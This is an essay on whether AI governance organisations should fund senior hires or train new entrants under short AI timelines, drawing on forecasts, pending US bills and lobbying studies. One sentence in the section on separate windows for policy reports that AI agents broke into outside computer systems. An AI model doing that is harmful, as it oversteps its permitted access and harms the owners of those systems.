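# Short AI timelines and the choice between hiring senior people and training new entrants in AI governance

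## What the argument says

One argument holds that if advanced AI is close, AI governance organisations focused on catastrophic risk should spend their money on senior hires rather than new entrants. AI governance is the work of shaping how governments, companies and international bodies make decisions about advanced AI. Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or comparable harm. The organisations working on it are mostly small and rely on donations. A senior hire has roughly ten or more years of relevant experience, can act without supervision and brings existing contacts. A new entrant is early in their career and needs training and supervision before working independently.

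Some AI governance staff do legal or technical research that bears on policy, and some advise officials on bills or technical standards. Others do advocacy, trying to persuade officials or the public to adopt a policy. A few organisations train people and place them in government offices. Research takes the largest share. The 2026 essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* puts the ratio in US AI safety at about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

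Many of these people are young, mainly because the field is. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, only a few dozen people worked full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. Because the field has grown so fast, few people have long experience in it. It also recruits where young people are, through university groups and fellowships. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, counted roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy roles, and guessed that several hundred people complete them each year. Older outsiders have no comparable route. In the 2026 interview study *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, which drew on eight sources at AI safety organisations, the usual way into non-research jobs was a personal connection. One interviewee said their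 colleagues were much younger on average than in any other sector where they had worked.

### The earlier default: train people and wait

For years the standard answer was to train young people so that they could have influence later. Allan Dafoe gave the reasoning in *AI Governance* (2020). He was the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and 80,000 Hours later introduced him as director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. The field was tiny when he wrote, and GovAI reported a core team of nine researchers for 2020.

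Dafoe used a two-stage model in which research produces assets that later help someone, perhaps a general or a chief executive, make important decisions well. In what he called the product model, the asset is a written answer to a specific question, much as vaccine research yields a vaccine. He estimated that about 80% of the value of governance research came instead from the competence researchers gain along the way, their authority and connections, and the screening, training and placing of junior people. The figure is a personal judgment, and he offered no data for it.

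Dafoe's historical example was the attempt to bring nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs as early as 1913, but the outcome depended on bargains, misunderstandings and personalities that nobody could have foreseen then. Dafoe concluded that a plan written many years ahead would almost certainly fail, and that the useful preparation was to have adaptable experts on hand with trusted access to the people in power. This is a good reason to invest in people rather than documents, but a weaker reason to invest in young people, since Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer, whom Dafoe credits with the technical brilliance behind the most serious plan for control, were already eminent by 1945.

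Dafoe conceded in a footnote that written products matter more as problems become urgent and need a solution, although experts' tacit knowledge remains critical even then. He also wrote that the more one expects superintelligence (AI with abilities vastly beyond human ones) to emerge soon from rapid self-improvement, the more sense it makes to focus on the groups most likely to build it.

In *AGI timelines in governance*, Campos (2022) linked the choice of strategy to when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. AGI means roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Campos was 90% confident that general community building is a comparatively better strategy if AGI comes after 2030. If it comes sooner, he favoured work on the security mindset and corporate governance of the companies already building it.

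For his 2023 survey of hiring needs, Sam Clarke interviewed a small number of people who were hiring at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies. Zurek considers the survey by far the most comprehensive public post on the subject. By then, these employers wanted researchers who could develop their own agenda, including concrete policy proposals, and some company teams wanted people who could help put a policy into effect. Few recent graduates can do either. But the employers did not insist on long careers, and they considered experience in or near government very helpful but not strictly necessary.

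### The premises

In the same year Successif, an organisation that helps mid-career professionals move into AI safety and governance, stated the argument outright. With less time before the risks materialise, it reasoned, the field has to draw on professionals who do not need years of study before they can do the job. Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The window of influence may close within a few years. The window of influence is the period in which policy can still change how advanced AI turns out. This premise leans on short timelines, the view that AI able to replace top human researchers will probably arrive within a few years. The window may close before such AI arrives, for example if governments have by then committed themselves to a race.
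2. New entrants take longer than that to gain influence. Ramp-up time is the time between hiring someone and that person's full usefulness. For a newcomer it includes learning how an agency or a legislature works, and also rising to a post where anyone asks for their opinion.
3. Experienced people can act at once. They already have the judgment and the acquaintances, and need only learn the subject.
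4. Organisations should therefore move money from training new entrants to recruiting senior people.

The conclusion is that the next dollar should go to hiring senior people rather than training new entrants. This follows even if newcomers are useful, provided that a senior hire achieves more for the same money in the time left to influence AI governance.

"At once" is probably too strong. Several interviewees in *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, whereas professional judgment and outside relationships take years to build. One organisation hired a senior person with no AI safety background to deal with outside institutions, and that person was effective within weeks. A reader who commented on the study doubted that anyone could learn the field so fast without a great deal of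 individual mentoring. The interviews also dealt mostly with operations and management jobs, where a shallow grasp of AI does less damage than in policy design.

*New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* reports on 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience, who described entering AI safety as the most complicated career move they had made. So a senior person may also lose months before starting work, and ramp-up time measured from hiring does not include those months.

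The argument also depends on policy still being able to achieve something on a short schedule, an assumption its supporters seldom state. In 2022, Campos was 70% confident that national government policy would not have strong effects if AGI came before 2030. If he was right, a well-connected policy veteran is least valuable when timelines are short, which is when the argument recommends hiring one, and the money might do more good inside the AI companies.

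### The objections

There are four main ones.

- Scarcity and cost: experienced people are expensive and there are few of them (people with policy experience are among the hardest to find, according to 80,000 Hours' *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*), so money taken out of training may buy very little.
- Entrenched views: senior people may suffer from cognitive entrenchment, the hypothesis that deep expertise fixes a person's way of seeing problems and makes adapting to new rules harder.
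- Weaker commitment: senior people may have less commitment, meaning that they put reducing catastrophic risk less far ahead of other policy aims, and with enough of them in charge an organisation may undergo mission drift, a gradual shift in what it works for, away from its founding purpose.
- The loss if timelines prove longer: an organisation that stops training now will have nobody coming up behind its senior staff if advanced AI takes another fifteen years.

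Accounts of hiring often raise the objection about commitment. Zurek describes, on anecdotal evidence, a market for senior operations staff that mostly offers "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors". A grantmaker in AI governance told Zurek that it is usually better to hire a committed young person and give them time to learn, since commitment does not depend on experience. Short timelines leave less time for that learning. Employers also disagree about how to recognise commitment. Some employers in *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* screened for it before anything else. Others thought that anyone willing to accept the field's salaries had already shown enough of it. The study suggests that hiring managers may mistake a newcomer's unfamiliar vocabulary for a lack of concern.

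Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing how probable each scenario is against how much an organisation could achieve in it. Someone can think short timelines are likely and still expect to achieve more in longer ones. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* treats the dates as deeply uncertain and considers what portfolio of work the whole field should hold, which leaves room for a division of labour. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests that people in key government roles should concentrate on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all assign the same probabilities. On this view, it can be right for one organisation to recruit veterans while another keeps training new entrants.

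### Three meanings of "senior"

"Senior" can refer to skill, contacts or formal standing. An organisation that advertises for senior people without saying which of these it lacks may well hire the wrong person.

Skill is the ability to do difficult work well without supervision. A skilled research manager, for example, can pick questions worth answering, notice early that a project is failing, and turn a junior analyst's draft into something an official can use. Most of that ability remains useful after a change of employer or government. But skill does not bring access, and even a superb research manager may not know anyone in Congress.

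A former congressional chief of staff offers contacts, having run a legislator's office. They know which committee aides write bills and can get them on the phone. The value is in relationships with the particular people who hold those jobs now. But a former chief of staff may be unable to tell whether a proposed test for dangerous AI capabilities makes sense, and would be a poor choice to supervise the researchers who can.

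Formal standing is permission or authority that an institution grants. A defence official with a security clearance, which is a government's permission for a named person to see classified information, can read intelligence about a foreign AI programme and sit in meetings that colleagues without clearance cannot enter, however able they are. Zurek notes that some public posts also require citizenship or a particular degree. An employer cannot obtain such standing quickly. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) warns that US hiring and clearance procedures are not adequate for bringing in outside AI experts as fast as a national security crisis would demand. But a clearance does not extend to the rest of the holder's team, and the holder may have no experience of managing research and few friends in the legislature.

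A dispute in Brussels shows that people with standing in an institution may not have the skill a job there requires. The European Commission needed a lead scientific adviser for its AI Office. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel urged it not to appoint one of its own staff. An internal official would already have had standing in the institution, but they thought such an official was unlikely to have the scientific credentials. They also thought that without a well-qualified adviser the office would struggle to attract other scientists.

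### What would count as evidence

The claim that newcomers mature too late is the easiest to check, at least in principle. The test is whether people who finished a policy fellowship two years ago are already drafting legislation or running a government team, or are still taking notes for someone else. If they are already doing senior work, the claim is wrong for those routes. The claim about the window is harder to check, because a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive does not give the date of the last decision that could have changed its course.

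The evidence for hiring senior people has to cover each kind of seniority separately. Proof that contacts provide access would support hiring former political staff but would be irrelevant to hiring research managers. If those contacts lose their value when a former boss leaves office, the benefit is real but short-lived. Experiments on how experts cope with changed rules are relevant only to skill.

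Years of policy work may also teach people little. The governance grantmaker who spoke to Zurek argued that feedback in policy work is so weak and slow that even advocates seldom learn which of their actions did any good, and pointed to how strongly advocates disagree with one another. The grantmaker entered the profession young, and so has a personal stake in this view. If the grantmaker is right, long experience adds less skill, but contacts and formal standing keep whatever value they have.

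Whether funders should move money from training new entrants to hiring senior people depends on how organisations with different staff perform, which is hard to compare. Organisations with well-known staff may also have more money, and many groups usually claim credit for a new law. Senior and junior staff may also not be alternatives, because new entrants need supervision and well-connected veterans need someone to write briefings. An organisation that pairs a few senior people with a larger number of new entrants could therefore do better than one that hires only one kind. That would count against moving all the money out of training, but it would still support hiring the few senior people whom the juniors need. Direct evidence is limited. In spring 2026, Zurek found almost no public information on what governance organisations need from their hires. Much of the testing therefore has to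 rely on research from other fields and on what individual organisations have achieved with the staff they chose.

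## How the time left changes what a hire is worth

How much a senior hire or a new entrant can contribute depends on how long the window of influence stays open. An employer cannot know how long that will be, so it must decide whether to plan for the most likely length or for the length at which its staff could achieve the most.

### Reasons to plan for an early close

If advanced AI arrives soon, the people who already worry about it will be a large share of everyone who ever works on the problem, since governments, foundations and new recruits will have had little time to join them. Each person's work will count for more than if advanced AI takes twenty years, because by then there will be far more people and money.

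Preparing too late is also worse than preparing too early. An organisation that expects advanced AI in 2028 can change its plans in 2029 if it hasn't arrived, but one that expects it in 2040 can't go back and prepare if it arrives sooner.

Suppose that only 500 people will ever work on the problem, and that advanced AI is equally likely to arrive in ten years or in twenty. If it hasn't arrived after ten years, all 500 will spend the second decade preparing for the later date. Splitting the group evenly in the first decade would therefore give the later date more labour overall. To give both dates the same amount, all 500 would have to spend the first decade preparing for the earlier one. The field will probably grow, which gives the later date even more labour and strengthens the case for working on the earlier one now. But some work, such as training people, has to start early to be useful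 later.

Advocates also know more about the near future when they make plans. Someone planning for 2027 knows who will hold most of the important offices and which companies lead, but cannot know either for 2045.

The chance to influence advanced AI may end before the AI arrives, so there may be less time to act than the forecasts suggest. For example, the US president took office on 20 January 2025, but campaigners could no longer affect who it would be after election day, eleven weeks earlier. With AI, influence could also decline over several years, with no identifiable last day. But some choices would remain after such AI arrived, including how to deploy it and how to share what it produces.

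The main reason to plan for later dates is that many people in the field are too junior to hold an influential post within two years. If a company were a year away from building such AI, few people outside senior posts in governments and AI companies could do much about it. This gives people already in those posts a reason to plan for early dates. International agreements, and movements that grow by recruiting, also need more time than an early date allows. People who accept all of these points still disagree about how much weight to give early and later dates.

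### Direct work and money

Forethought's January 2026 note compares three possible dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, of 2035 and of 2045. For each date, Forethought defines a strategy's leverage as how much the strategy would achieve if that date were correct.

Researchers and policymakers who know the subject well and can start immediately probably have the most leverage to prevent an AI takeover if timelines are short, while funders probably have more if the date is nearer 2035. On the 2027 timeline, people are scarcer than money, and a donor could hardly spend tens of billions of dollars usefully with so little time to start projects and train staff. A later date lets organisations grow gradually and may also bring a long period in which donors can pay for AI systems to do the research. For improving the future in other ways, such as preventing a small group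 from seizing power, Forethought tentatively favours timelines longer than ten years.

Two authors writing for Forethought also estimated how good the future would be if humanity avoided a takeover. They put that value 30 to 50% higher for 2035 than for 2027, mainly because a sudden transition makes extreme concentration of power more likely. So someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point on the 2035 schedule would need to cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 schedule for the early work to be worth more.

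The authors have very little confidence in these figures. They call many of the inputs guesses, and their separate estimates of the future's absolute value differ by a factor of three to five. They say that on another day they might have ranked the short schedule highest. They also concede that the growth they expect on longer schedules might not happen, because the movement could fizzle out or its values could drift.

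Like a funder, an employer choosing between a senior hire and new entrants has money and needs to turn it into work. Recruiting a veteran is the fastest way to do that, but veterans are scarce, so extra money may be better spent on training people for the 2030s. The leverage that Forethought sees in immediate direct work belongs to people who can already do it, and a donor does not gain it just by wanting to hire them.

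### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative and not based on measurements. A budget buys either one senior hire or three new entrants. The senior hire contributes nothing for six months and then 3 units of useful work a year. Each new entrant contributes 0.2 units a year for two years. Their output then rises evenly to 2 units a year each at the end of year eight and stays there. The example ignores staff turnover and the cost of supervision.

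If the window closes after T years, the senior's total is 3 × (T − 0.5). The three new entrants together start at 0.6 units a year, and from year two their joint rate climbs by 0.9 each year until it reaches 6. Their total is:

- 0.6T for a window of up to two years
- 0.6T + 0.45(T − 2)² for two to eight years
- 21 + 6(T − 8) for longer than eight years.

| Window closes after | One senior hire | Senior hire at half value | Three new entrants |
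|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 years | 10.5 | 5.25 | 4.2 |
| 10 years | 28.5 | 14.25 | 33 |
| Average at odds of 50%, 30% and 20% | 10.35 | 5.2 | 8.31 |

The new entrants' total output catches up with the senior's after about 8.5 years. By the end of year eight they produce twice as much a year as the senior, but they are still 1.5 units behind in total. Forethought's middle date, the end of 2035, is about nine years away, so it falls just after break-even. If the window closes a year or two before the AI arrives, the senior will still have produced more in total.

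The half-value column represents a less committed senior hire, half of whose work serves other aims. The new entrants break even with that hire at about 4.8 years.

An employer who is unsure how much time is left can weight the total for each timeline by its probability. With a 50% chance of 1.5 years, 30% of four and 20% of ten, the fully committed senior is worth about a quarter more than the new entrants. The half-committed senior is worth much less than either. The senior's advantage disappears if weaker commitment reduces their value by more than about a fifth.

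The ten-year window has only a one-in-five chance, but it contributes 6.6 of the 8.31 units that new entrants average across all windows. It gives them more years to work, and they do their best work at the end. Years nine and ten account for 12 of the 33 units they produce in that window. The 1.5-year window is more than twice as likely but adds only 0.45 to their average. An employer that ignores the ten-year window because it is unlikely therefore ignores most of the reason to train new entrants.

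If the two shorter windows keep the same odds relative to each other, the ten-year window would have to be about 45% likely for new entrants to be a better choice than a fully committed senior, and about 4% likely for them to be a better choice than a half-committed one. Two employers with identical timelines could therefore reasonably make opposite choices because they judge the same candidate's commitment differently.

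Waiting to see how long the window lasts before training new entrants can produce less than committing to either option from the start. If an organisation employs the senior person for four years, finds the window still open, and then spends the money on three new entrants for the remaining six, it gets 21.3 units over the decade. It would have got 28.5 by keeping the senior person throughout, or 33 by training new entrants from the start.

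Junior staff who joined a few years ago do better in this comparison than beginners. After four years, each produces 0.8 units a year and is improving quickly. Three of them would produce 4.6 units over the next 1.5 years, against 3 for a newly recruited senior, and 16.8 over the next four years, against 10.5. They would cost more than beginners, but even if the budget covered only two of them, they would produce slightly more than the senior. So an employer convinced of short timelines has a reason to stop recruiting beginners and a stronger reason to keep the people it has already trained.

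Turnover would reduce the value of new entrants more than that of the senior hire, because so much of their value comes late. If one of the three new entrants leaves after two years, their ten-year total drops from 33 to 22.4, below the senior hire's total. The field loses less than the employer if that person goes to a government office and keeps working on AI. New entrants may also not improve on schedule if they have nobody to teach them. And adding up their individual values may overstate what they can do together, because three people worth one unit each may not be able to get a committee chair on the phone.

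### Forecasts in late 2026

The odds in the example are invented too, and forecasters disagree enough to reverse the result. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is among those who expect advanced AI soonest. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down a great deal. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

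Lifland and colleagues drew their main evidence from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The group calculated from these figures that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of reaching that speed-up by November at under 4%. Their methods now give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Some of the methods rely on staff estimates of how much AI helps them, which may be too high. The group published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, though it thought them very unlikely to change the conclusion.

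Several prominent researchers also have short timelines. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) that Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. His co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional figure of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

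In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation published in late November, Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%. They disagree about whether AI can keep improving AI research very quickly without more computing power. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence for this to be highly confident, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

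If the window stayed open until full automation, the two forecasts would favour different hires. Erdil's median would give at least even odds that it lasts more than ten years, which is long enough for the new entrants to be the better hire in the example. Kokotajlo's forecast would favour the senior, provided that the senior was committed. But the window may close well before automation, and then the case for the senior would be stronger under Erdil's forecast too.

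Recent experience suggests taking the early dates seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found nearly all of them too slow, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, did worst. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. However, Todd scored only forecasts of what AI would be able to do, so his results don't show when the window of influence will close.

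Forecasts also change faster than anyone can train staff. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for a system that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them, but by November they had changed their minds. An organisation that rewrote its hiring plan after each update would change the plan before anyone finished training.

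### Federal proposals and executive action

Even a successful advocate has to wait for a law to pass and then to take effect. By early December 2026 three substantial bills on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, were open in Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, relies on independent organisations to check models. It sets no binding federal safety standards.
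- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, also relies on independent checkers, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

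Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three and say its biggest problem is time. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if the president signed the bill in January 2027, those measures would not begin until mid-2028. On the AI Futures Project's forecast, companies would probably have had superhuman AI researchers for months by then. The bill is still a discussion draft with a single Republican sponsor. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking input on the text from experts and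 safety leaders.

Those sponsors can use someone who is able to mark up a liability clause this month, but probably not someone who starts learning about legislation in January. The 18-month delay would also create a different kind of work, because a new regulator would have to write standards and recruit evaluators. Technically trained newcomers might be ready for some of those jobs by 2028. The worked example assumes they would still be producing 0.2 units a year at that point, but that figure may be too low for jobs that depend more on recent technical knowledge than on knowing Washington.

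The executive branch has moved much faster. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then allowed them back on 1 July, less than three weeks later. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the resulting arrangement. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by early October the White House had unveiled a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By early December the force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An organisation cannot recruit anyone, senior or junior, in time to influence a decision made in three weeks, so it needs people whom the officials already know.

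### One window or several

The second half of 2026 looked more like several openings than one. In June, a bipartisan draft from Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Irwin's *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026) reported that Congress was occupied with other things in early September, although AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. The Senate was in recess until 14 September. By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

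Some opportunities to influence policy came later than expected. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. A month later, Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were reportedly discussing a bill, but a deal appeared far off. Democrats feared that Republicans would push through their own bill between the November election and the new Congress. By December there were three bills stronger than anything available in June, and a Democratic-controlled Congress was due in January.

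An advocate who missed September therefore had another chance in December. This weakens the idea that one imminent vote will settle everything, and it helps anyone who will still be improving when the next chance comes. But nobody will know in advance which chance is the last, and later chances are more limited. An early law may settle which agency is in charge and which models are covered, and later bills then start from those choices.

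The worked example adds up output over the whole period, which makes sense if opportunities to have influence keep arising. If everything depends on one decision at a known date, only the staff's ability on that date counts. Eighteen months from now, the senior would be five times as productive as the three new entrants together. But the new entrants' combined rate of output overtakes the senior's after about 4.7 years, long before their cumulative output does. Hiring the senior is therefore better if the one decision comes early, but training would be better if it is five years away.

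### Whether training can be faster

The argument for senior hires would weaken if newcomers matured sooner. Suppose each new entrant's output took one year instead of two to start rising, and four years instead of eight to reach 2 units a year. The new entrants would then break even with the senior after four years instead of 8.5. At the same 50, 30 and 20% odds, they would average about 13 units, compared with the senior's 10.35.

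One proposal aims for this kind of speed by having university AI safety groups focus on graduate students and skilled researchers who could do valuable work within two or three years. The groups would run selective courses and small gatherings instead of large events. Technically able students who could not contribute to technical safety research in that time would move towards governance, where there is less established work to master. The groups would also seek out graduate students in public policy.

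Students would practise by answering government requests for comment, in which an agency asks the public for views on a planned policy. Each student would treat one to three of the questions as a research project, supervised by a professor if possible. Policy organisations spend a lot of time on such responses, so the student would learn what the job is like and might also affect a real decision. Under the proposal, groups would still document their work and prepare successors, partly because timelines may turn out longer than expected.

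Selecting for experience may be a mistake even over a two-year horizon. One objection to the proposal is that people with little background in AI safety have often produced some of the field's best work, so undergraduates may be a better choice than graduate students. The evidence is anecdotal and mostly concerns technical research, where people can judge a result on its merits, whoever produced it. In governance, an undergraduate who writes an excellent memo on export controls still has to get someone to read it.

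Newcomers can also be useful before they finish training. A doctoral student has some authority on campus and often has enough free time to organise other students, so 0.2 units a year is probably too low for such a student. AI may take over some of the tasks juniors learn from, which could speed up their training or leave them with less to practise on.

Courses and consultation responses mainly build skill and knowledge of the subject. Newcomers also have more to learn than when hardly any AI regulation existed, because they now have to follow several federal bills, the administration's own controls and a growing body of state law. Contacts and formal standing are harder to gain quickly. A student who has responded to an agency's consultation may understand how it writes rules and still know nobody who works there. If access depends mostly on contacts and clearances, faster courses will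 shorten ramp-up time by much less than half.

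## What connections and clearances buy: the lobbying studies

Lobbying is one of the few kinds of policy work in which researchers can estimate the monetary value of contacts. The US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 makes lobbyists report their clients, issues and the money involved, and economists have matched those reports to the lobbyists' earlier careers. Businesses and trade groups do much of the spending, so the results apply only loosely to a donor-funded organisation working on AI.

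A former Senate aide has both contacts and knowledge, and clients paying a high fee could be paying for either. In a survey published in 1989, lobbyists rated their knowledge of policy and procedure above their personal connections, but they had an obvious reason to give that answer.

### When a senator leaves office

Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, separated the value of contacts from that of knowledge by studying what happened to lobbyists' revenue when a senator they had once worked for left the Senate. The departure takes away a lobbyist's contact in power but not their knowledge of legislation, so a sudden fall in revenue points to the value of that connection.

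Revenue fell by 24% immediately and stayed lower for a long time. *The Power of K Street*, an earlier summary of the research by the same economists, put the loss at about $177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist's practice and found that it lasted at least three years. The loss was larger when the politician was more senior, and when the politician was a senator rather than a representative. Lobbyists whose former boss had left were also more likely to quit lobbying.

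Revenue dropped at the moment the senator left. If the explanation were that weaker aides work for weaker politicians and their fortunes decline together, revenue would have slid gradually. The drop also appeared in a small number of cases where the senator left unexpectedly, according to the working paper extract in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010).

The 24% reflects only the value of a former aide's connection to the senator they worked for. Some of the remaining revenue also comes from connections, because the aide knows other senators and their staff.

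Even so, a loss of that size would make the new entrants the better choice in the worked example, where a senior hire averages 10.35 units of useful work and three new entrants average 8.31. Taking 24% off the senior's output from the first day would leave about 7.9 units. Revenue is a poor stand-in for useful work, so this is only a rough guide to how much may depend on one politician staying in office.

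### Whether lobbyists follow people or issues

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, used records of about 37,000 federal lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to that politician's campaign. The median donation was only $500, so they treated it as a sign of an existing relationship. The measure misses many real ties. It picked up about 40% of the links that Blanes i Vidal and colleagues had identified between former aides and the senators or representatives they had worked for.

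In their main test, the economists studied politicians who changed committees. Connected lobbyists tended to follow the politician to the new subject. If lobbyists sold knowledge of an issue, a health lobbyist should have stayed with health when a friendly politician moved from the health committee to defence. A connection raised the overlap between the lobbyist's new issues and the politician's new ones by 17 to 77%, depending on what else they controlled for. They found this only when the lobbyist and the politician belonged to the same party, and the effect was stronger among lobbyists who did not specialise.

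Expertise did help people reach politicians from the other party. About 17% of the non-specialists connected to a given politician belonged to the opposing party, and the share among specialists was about 9 percentage points higher. This is consistent with politicians wanting reliable information and being willing to hear it from opponents. But specialists from the other party made up only 7.6% of the lobbyists connected to a typical politician, while non-specialists from the politician's own party made up 59%.

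Clients paid more for contacts than for expertise. The economists compared over 190,000 reports from outside lobbyists, who work for a lobbying firm instead of directly for the client. Having a specialist in one of the report's issues added 3 to 5% to the bill, while having someone with a relevant connection added 8 to 10%, or roughly $5,000 to $6,300 on an average bill of $63,200. In a separate comparison of individual lobbyists with at least six active years, specialists earned no premium. People who had worked in the White House earned 12 to 15% more, even after the economists allowed for their other connections.

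The value of contacts also depended on which party held power. Lobbyists with Republican ties earned up to 30% more than those with Democratic ties in the first year of George W. Bush's second term, when Republicans controlled both Congress and the presidency. The advantage shrank once Democrats took Congress.

By contrast, specialists in an issue did not earn more when spending on it surged. Generalists began lobbying on it too, and the specialists' share of its lobbyists fell. This supports the claim that a well-connected outsider can learn enough about AI to start work. It also suggests that a small organisation with good contacts will soon have to compete with generalists whose contacts are better.

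Expertise can be useful even if it earns lobbyists only a low premium. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that it may be easy to bring in from universities or industry, so nobody has to pay a lobbyist extra for it. Their measure of specialisation is also a crude test of knowledge, because it is based on how narrowly a lobbyist's assignments were spread. Someone who worked only on farm subsidies would count as a specialist however little they understood them. And people who can judge a safety test for an advanced AI model may be much scarcer than experts on most issues before Congress were in 2008.

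Bertrand and colleagues tested whether contacts and expertise are worth more together than separately, which would be a reason for mixed staffing, and found no meaningful extra premium. But they measured fees, and a client may pay no more for a meeting where someone can answer the technical questions, even if that meeting is more likely to change an official's mind.

### Former colleagues and the revolving door

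A politician's former aides also know one another. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists and the Value of Congressional Staff Connections* (2018), Joshua McCrain matched lobbying reports to the employment histories of congressional staff. He found that connections to former co-workers still in Congress were the main reason former staff were worth more than other lobbyists. In *Cashing In On Connections*, he puts the extra reward at hundreds of thousands of dollars, depending on whom the former staffer knows.

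An employer should therefore consider how widely a candidate's contacts are spread. Someone who knows 20 aides in different offices loses less from a single election defeat than someone who relies on a former boss. A junior aide can build such a network too, though a chief of staff with 15 years in the job will know more people, and more of them will hold senior posts.

Later research also finds that connections raise revenue. When lobbying firms lost a lobbyist to a federal government job between 2001 and 2020, their revenue rose by 36%, or roughly $320,000 a year. The firms offered the new connection to existing clients as a premium service, and links to congressional offices were worth more than links to executive agencies. So an AI governance organisation may gain access when a junior analyst leaves for a job in Congress, although a nonprofit has no right to expect favours from a former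 employee.

Studies of registered lobbyists probably also leave out some of the value of contacts. When lobbying firms hired former congressional officials who did not register as lobbyists, the firms' revenue rose by 10 to 20%, mostly from new clients.

But some senior hires cannot use their best contacts straight away. Under a 2007 law, former congressional staff who earned at least 75% of a member's salary may not lobby their old employers in Congress for one year after leaving. Chiefs of staff often earn more than that. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that staff kept their pay just under the threshold, which keeps open their option to lobby.

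If the senior hire in the worked example came straight from Congress and could do useful work only through their old office, the ban might delay the start of that work from month six to month 12. Their output in an 18-month window would then fall from 3 units to 1.5. Few jobs depend that heavily on one office, and a senior hire can advise colleagues during the ban. Someone who left Congress over a year ago avoids the ban, but some of the people they knew will also have left.

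The supply of former staff rises after elections. LegiStorm, which tracks congressional staff, counted 866 moves from Congress into lobbying in 2025, up sharply from 2024. Another wave is likely in 2027, after the midterms. Employers will then have more candidates, but many will be available because their boss lost or retired, which also reduces the value of their contacts.

### What the fees leave out

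Revenue measures what clients will pay, and clients may pay for a meeting that has no effect on policy. *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, a review of the research by Bombardini and Trebbi, lists how lobbying affects governments' choice of policies as one of the field's main unresolved problems.

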